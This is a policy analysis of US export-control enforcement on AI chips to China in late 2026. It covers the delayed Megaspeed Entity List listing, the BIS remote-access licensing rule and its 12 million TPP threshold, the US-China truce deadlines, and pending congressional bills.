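On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). He did not say why Commerce had waited, but said he was "frustrated" because Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100 (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). This is a strange description of the policy, since Trump had approved sales of the more powerful H200 a year earlier.

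The interagency committee that decides on listings adds names by majority vote (Federal Register, 2024), and the Trade Representative has no seat on it. If State, Defense and the Treasury all wanted the listing and the Treasury took part, they had three of the five votes. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would also have needed the Energy Department's vote. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so most likely the proposal never came to a vote or Commerce did not act on the result. No record of a vote has become public.

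Unnamed sources told Axios that the listing was delayed because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, resisted it out of concern that it could worsen trade tensions with China. Kessler reportedly told other officials that the decision was Lutnick's. Lutnick had received a memorandum on the security concerns in May, before Trump's trip to China, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Axios also described a confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick in the White House on 5 November, the day BIS filed its extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension. A Commerce spokesperson said the two men "had no such conversation".

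In the joint statement of 17 November, Commerce took credit for starting the investigation and did not explain why Megaspeed was not on the list. Chris McGuire, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the facts "just don't add up". He claimed Megaspeed had kept buying chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered its subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

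BIS listed Megaspeed six days later, along with six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Sellers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim that any diversion had occurred.

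A listing does not require proof of diversion, so BIS could have acted on much the same grounds in 2025, unless it learned something important in the meantime. It also named the six linked companies individually, and while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing would not cover any new subsidiary.

### Rival explanations for weak enforcement

The trade talks best explain why Chinese companies stopped being listed. The additions stopped at the time of the Busan meeting, the companies that officials had flagged were mostly ones whose listing would anger Beijing, and fines on American companies continued. Megaspeed fits this explanation less well. Bessent, who led the negotiations with China, said that he and the Trade Representative, who took part in them, both wanted the company listed. If they thought the truce could survive the listing, the talks were at most an excuse for someone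 else's reluctance. However, Bessent gave this account only after the delay had become embarrassing.

The timing is ambiguous too. BIS listed Megaspeed on the Monday after Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, which is consistent with officials waiting for the summit to pass. But it had issued the much broader remote-access rule the week before, when the risk to the summit was greatest. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed that rule. This suggests the obstacle was inside Commerce and the White House could bypass it when it wanted to.

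Lobbying could explain such an obstacle. Customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, about 8 percent of the total, in the three months to 26 July 2026, and Huang had helped to reverse the H20 restrictions the year before, as Observer noted. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the Megaspeed investigation. The New York Times also alleged that Lutnick tried to weaken the rules on AI chips, and that the operator of a Malaysian data centre built to serve a Chinese technology company is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he once led and his sons now run (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*).

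None of this shows that lobbying delayed the listing. Nvidia had officially stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so it should have had little left to lose. Its interests also do not explain why CXMT stayed off the list. Toolmakers that supply CXMT would have had a reason to lobby to keep it off, but separate campaigns by different companies would then all have had to succeed at once. A single decision to protect the truce is a simpler explanation.

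The Justice Department's investigation may be a less political reason for the delay. Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), and prosecutors often ask other agencies not to disturb a case. But Megaspeed had known it was under suspicion since the June 2025 visit, so a listing would not have alerted it, and BIS eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open.

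A shortage of staff explains failures to find smugglers better than it explains failures to act on what officials already knew. BIS had a file on Megaspeed from 2024, and officials had flagged more than 100 other companies. Staff shortages might still explain why the listings of Turkish and Emirati companies also stopped. They would also help explain a low number of visits to data centres, which matters more for diversion than the number of companies listed.

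Hidden ownership makes diversion easier, but US officials still identified Megaspeed. The delay began after that, so hidden ownership cannot explain it.

The trade talks probably weakened one part of enforcement, the public listing of Chinese companies. There is much less evidence that they weakened the policing of shipments, and no reliable figure for how many more chips reached China as a result. The effect of the missing listings on AI chips is also uncertain, because a company headquartered in China already needs a licence for them. The delay in listing Megaspeed may have mattered more, because a listing in late 2025 would have required a licence for every American product the company bought, whoever owned it.

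Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish these explanations. Minutes of the listing committee would show whether and when the departments voted on Megaspeed and the 100 flagged companies. If drafts were ready and senior officials withdrew them before summits, the talks were the likely cause. If the companies that stayed off the list were mainly large customers of American firms, lobbying would look more important. The number of end-use checks per available officer would show whether BIS was short of staff or was using them differently.

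The truce's next deadline may also provide a test of whether BIS has problems that the trade deal did not cause. If the truce ends in January 2027 and BIS lists dozens of Chinese companies within weeks, it must have had the files ready and enough staff. A long delay after the talks had failed would point to such problems.

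## The remote-access rule of November 2026

Even if BIS had caught every smuggler, Chinese companies could still have rented the same chips in other countries and used them over the internet. In November 2026, about a week after it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, BIS began to require licences for large rentals.

BIS released the rule on 15 or 16 November (accounts differ), and it took effect on 19 November. According to *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, a page on the BIS website, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

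Until then, officials had mainly issued warnings. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it told suppliers that a data centre training AI models for companies headquartered in China was a red flag. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS was concerned about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A data centre that rented chips to a Chinese online retailer had little reason to think the warning applied to it.

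### How many chips make 12 million TPP

A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the seller knows that the data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the 12 million limit applies to the total for all the chips involved.

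An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H200. The B200, from the newer Blackwell series, has about 36,000.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

TechCrunch put the first figure at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At eight chips per server, the limit is about 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s. In November 2025, the Emirati company G42 received permission to buy about a hundred times as many chips.

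The threshold still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same TPP. With 759 chips, just under the limit, the same job would take about five months. Developers of larger models need far more chips, as well as computing power for experiments that never become products.

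WilmerHale called the threshold low, noting that the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. That exception allowed up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). But the old limit applied to whatever a data centre bought, whoever its customers were, while the new threshold counts only what it provides to companies from the restricted countries. A data centre in Norway with 10,000 H100s and no such customers therefore stays outside this part of the rule.

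Because operators might divide the work between sites, BIS counts "linked" data centres together if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. An operator serving a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Thailand would be providing about 12.6 million TPP if it ran the two sites as one system.

The rule is less clear when one data centre has several Chinese customers. If two of them rent 500 H100s each, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) found that the rule does not clearly settle whether operators must add these together. There may also be a gap when one customer uses several operators. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would have 7,000 chips,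 but none of the operators would exceed the limit unless their sites counted as linked. Training one large model across ten separate sites would be slow, but running finished models that way is much easier.

### Chips that have already arrived

Unlike most end-use controls, which depend on what the seller knows when it ships the goods, this rule continues to apply after delivery. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys 3,000 H100s in good faith and rents 500 of them to a company in Shenzhen. A year later the customer asks for another 300, which would bring its total to 12.6 million TPP. The operator now needs a licence from BIS, even though no chip has moved.

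BIS reaches this result by treating the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", the EAR's term for a transfer within one foreign country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers must tell their customers about the requirement when they supply chips without a licence. The rule also applies to a server maker that builds American chips into a foreign product if the maker knows of the restricted use, because BIS has ruled out the de minimis test in that case.

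The control also covers a data centre's customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains AI models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or merely provides models to one. A French developer that rented chips in Norway and supplied a model to a Chinese carmaker could therefore create a licensing problem for the Norwegian operator, which may not know about the carmaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expected operators to rewrite their contracts to get information about their customers' clients.

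Sellers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Holland & Knight noted that this covers control as well as ownership, whereas the Affiliates Rule largely covered only ownership. Some companies that traced their customers' owners for the Affiliates Rule can use the results now, even though BIS has suspended that rule. Because companies that supply data centres have a new reason to trace ownership, it is also harder to tell whether the suspension discouraged companies from preparing for the Affiliates Rule.

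The rule makes an exception for computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. The seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping site could use rented chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, but it would lose the exception if it used the same chips to write product descriptions, because the exception doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or other new content.

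The Business Times reported that Chinese companies can still rent capacity in data centres in the United States. The rule controls chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in an American data centre. American officials can also inspect a data centre in Texas, or order it to cut off a customer, far more easily than one in Malaysia.

### Did BIS already have this power?

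BIS once advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over access through the cloud. WilmerHale took this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law, and questioned whether existing law allows every part of the rule.

The rule's legal basis is strongest for new shipments, because the EAR have long restricted goods based on their intended use. A seller that knows its chips will serve a restricted company is in much the same position as one that knows its valves will go into a weapons plant. The legal basis is weaker for chips already installed, because an operator that signs a new customer has not moved the chips or given them to anyone. To uphold the rule in that case, a court would have to accept that letting someone use a machine remotely amounts to transferring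 it.

Since October 2023, sellers have needed a licence when advanced chips are "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS claimed that this requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. According to BIS, it also covers a Chinese company that buys them indirectly or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

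The two tests can give different answers. The examples below assume that the seller knows how much one Chinese company will use.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s that one Chinese company uses | Aggregate TPP for that company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 6.3 million | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | No | No |
| 3,000 | 800 | 12.6 million | Yes | No |
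| 1,000 | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes | Yes |

BIS reads the 2023 rule as requiring a licence for chips for the first data centre, even though the customer uses far less than 12 million TPP. Small data centres built for a single Chinese client are therefore at risk over sales that may be three years old.

A lawyer writing in National Law Review ridiculed this as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power. The criticism is fair, since BIS had earlier advised operators that the service was outside the EAR and did not stop the construction of data centres that plainly served Chinese customers. But claiming that large rentals had been restricted since 2023 allowed Washington to tell Beijing that it was enforcing an old control and had not added one during the truce.

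### Ninety days for existing operators

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the restricted countries must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stressed that the operator must have the licence by that date, so applying on the last day would be too late.

BIS did not define "significant volume". According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that the term means more than 12 million TPP. BIS also did not explain what happens to an operator that applies in time and receives no answer, one of several questions that Legal 500 listed as open. Such an operator could cut off a large customer and perhaps face a lawsuit, or keep serving the customer and risk its own future supply of chips.

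Officials will review applications case by case, but BIS has not published the factors they will weigh. Under the rule's text, they could approve most existing contracts, in which case the rule would mainly be a way to collect information about who rents chips. They could also refuse nearly all of them, which would remove a major source of China's computing power. Washington could switch from one approach to the other without publishing a new rule.

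The order of the deadlines matters, because the truce ends before the 90 days do.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way on 19 November must arrive to escape the new licence requirements |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at a G20 summit in Florida |
| 10 January 2027 | The truce ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the rule are due |
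| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres must have their licences |

Chinese negotiators will therefore probably have to decide whether to extend the truce before they know how many licences BIS will grant. They could ask for approvals as part of an extension, as they did with the H20.

### Five countries and the Emirates

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

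Officials will judge these applications partly on how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Malaysia promised to align with US controls in a trade agreement it has not ratified. The new rule puts similar pressure on Malaysia without an agreement, because Malaysian companies may wait longer for chips if their government is uncooperative. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Power use is a helpful check because an operator that claims to run thousands of chips but uses little electricity may have sent them elsewhere.

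Singapore may find the cooperation test hard to accept. Its police have complained that US officials were slow to help them get information from an American server maker. BIS will also review sales to Singapore more strictly than sales to some countries it has restricted for years. A&O Shearman reports that BIS will presume approval for countries in the older groups D:1 and D:4, which include much of the Middle East, but will review sales to the five new countries case by case.

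Sellers do not need this licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but they must send BIS a monthly report of each sale, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the chips' TPP. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore expand more quickly than a Malaysian competitor. It has no advantage in serving Chinese customers, because the 12 million TPP limit also applies to American operators abroad.

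BIS treated the United Arab Emirates more generously. In July 2026 it had moved the country into a group of close partners, citing military ties and Emirati efforts to prevent diversion. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can now receive advanced chips there without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. Other buyers need a licence, which BIS will presumptively grant.

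The November rule kept these terms, though G42 would still need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The difference from Malaysia may reflect better security in Abu Dhabi. But the Emirates also pledged heavy investment in the United States, and BIS has published no comparison of diversion in the two countries.

BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible responses include listing companies and restricting imports from the country concerned. In the usual bargain, Washington relaxes an export control to get better terms of trade, but here it would restrict imports to make a government enforce one. For Malaysia, which already faces a proposed US tariff, losing electronics sales could matter far more than losing chips.

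### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Eighteen months after announcing that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS removed it from the regulations. The removal eliminated the country tiers, the control on model weights, and the exceptions that accompanied the worldwide licence requirement. BIS noted that the rule had never been enforced.

It kept two parts: a licence exception that lets manufacturers outside the restricted countries receive chips for development and production, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Without that worldwide reach, a chip made in Taiwan might have escaped US control once a manufacturer built it into a server in a third country.

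The old rule limited how much computing power most countries could acquire, on the theory that large numbers of chips would be hard to keep from China. The new rule lets a country build as much as it likes if it can get the licences, and concentrates on who uses the chips. This offends allies less and addresses the concern more directly, but it is harder to enforce. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but finding out whose model they are training requires examining contracts and computer records, which the customer can disguise by renting through another company.

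BIS also stopped controlling model weights directly, but it kept some indirect control through chips. An American developer no longer needs a licence under the EAR's special category for model weights to send them abroad. But if it trains or runs the model in a foreign data centre for a Chinese customer, the data centre might need a licence for its chips.

The new licence requirement for chips whose designers lack "approved" or "authorized" status unexpectedly disrupted some companies headquartered in Israel. Such companies cannot become authorized, according to Holland & Knight, so those without approval were affected immediately.

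### The rule and the Shenzhen summit

When the rule was released, Trump and Xi were due to meet later that week at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Officials also expected to hold a first US-China dialogue on AI safety. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry demanded talks, saying the rule ran counter to the two leaders' understandings. "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures," it warned, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026).

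The published Busan terms do not forbid new chip controls, so the ministry must have meant the unwritten bargain described in news reports. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, wrote that Washington was presenting the measures as closing loopholes and that much would depend on whether Beijing accepted this. BIS described the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", which fits his account. Beijing had the better argument on the substance, because most operators had understood large rentals to be lawful, and sales to a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers had not needed a licence before.

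Investors also treated the rule as new. On 17 November, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent at their lowest, while shares in the Chinese foundry SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent on hopes of more demand for Chinese chips.

The summit went ahead and the rule stayed in force. On 24 November, three days before the deadline, China extended its pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. It could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. That threat was serious because China makes 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a promise from the May summit.

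The security explanation for the rule is that chip rental had become too large to ignore, and that a control on buying chips makes little sense if the same company can rent them. This does not explain why Washington acted that particular week, for which Bloomberg's report points to domestic politics. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. Both events strengthened the officials and lawmakers who wanted tighter controls, and for the moment Huang was not there to argue against them.

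A third possibility is that Washington wanted a concession to offer China. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also led the negotiations with China. WilmerHale saw the statement as a sign that departments had disagreed about issuing the rule. Bessent would have known how useful a new control could be in the next round of talks, and case-by-case licensing makes this one easy to relax. But no official has described it as leverage, and there are no reports that Washington offered in Shenzhen to relax it. Domestic politics better explains the timing, though the rule could become a bargaining chip even if it wasn't intended as one.

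There are also several explanations for China's restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was waiting patiently for the United States to decide what it wanted to do, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the rest of the truce while remaining able to escalate if Washington went further. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis before the 2027 Communist Party congress, where he is likely to seek a fourth term.

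Trump had lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, believed this would reassure Beijing that the president still favoured selling chips to China. Wilder thought China had probably already planned the extension but might have announced it a few days early as a message to Trump. Bloomberg found no evidence that the events were connected.

Zhou's explanation is the most convincing because Beijing cannot yet know how much harm the rule will do. BIS has until February to decide the first applications, and a short extension lets China reconsider in January with almost no downside. An American investigation of foreign overproduction, which may lead to new tariffs, is also due to finish by the end of the year. Retaliating in November would have used up a strong threat before Beijing knew either result.

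Beijing's response to the remote-access rule so far counts against the prediction that trading away one control brings faster retaliation against the next. In October 2025, Beijing announced its own controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule, but this time it only protested. However, it had less need for new controls because it could bring back suspended ones in January. It could also use Decree 835, its blocking law, against a foreign data centre that dropped Chinese customers to comply with the remote-access rule.

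### Bills to limit the president's discretion

BIS issued the remote-access rule on its own authority, and the president can have BIS loosen it in the same way. Several bills would give Congress more say over technology controls, but they differ in how much they would limit a president who wanted to make a deal.

| Bill | Main change | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Congress could block exports of advanced chips to China | House committee approved it in January 2026 |
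| Remote Access Security Act | BIS would have explicit power over remote access | House passed it in January 2026, but it was not law by 18 November |
| Chip Security Act | Chips would need built-in security features | Before both chambers in March 2026 |
| MATCH Act | BIS would have to extend controls to toolmakers in countries that did not match them | Not law by late November, though a sponsor expected it to go into the defence bill |

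The Remote Access Security Act has the most support of the bills on chips. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed it by an overwhelming majority. The act would help BIS defend the November rule in court. But it would add to the administration's powers without requiring their use, so a president could still approve every application after a summit.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, for instance by having chips report their location. The American chip industry's association opposed it in March, saying the technology was untested and might not be feasible (SIA, 2026). Features like location reporting would help BIS find diverted chips but would not restrict what the president could license.

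The AI Overwatch Act comes closest to taking chips out of trade negotiations, because Congress could stop a sale that the president had approved. But the bill is modeled on the process for arms sales, in which Congress can pass a resolution against a sale and the president can veto it. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The bill's main effect might be to make the administration explain each large chip sale in advance, which would at least make an unwritten bargain harder to hide.

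A fixed legal limit would bind the president more tightly. In early December 2025 senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips above the existing limits for 30 months. Trump approved sales of the H200 four days later. The same month, negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. That act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. BIS included a milder version of this requirement in its H200 rule in January 2026.

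The defence bill is the most likely way to pass any of these measures, because Congress passes one every year and presidents rarely veto it. Congress used it in 2019 to set conditions on removing Huawei from the Entity List. Congress has little time, because bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, a week before the truce expires.
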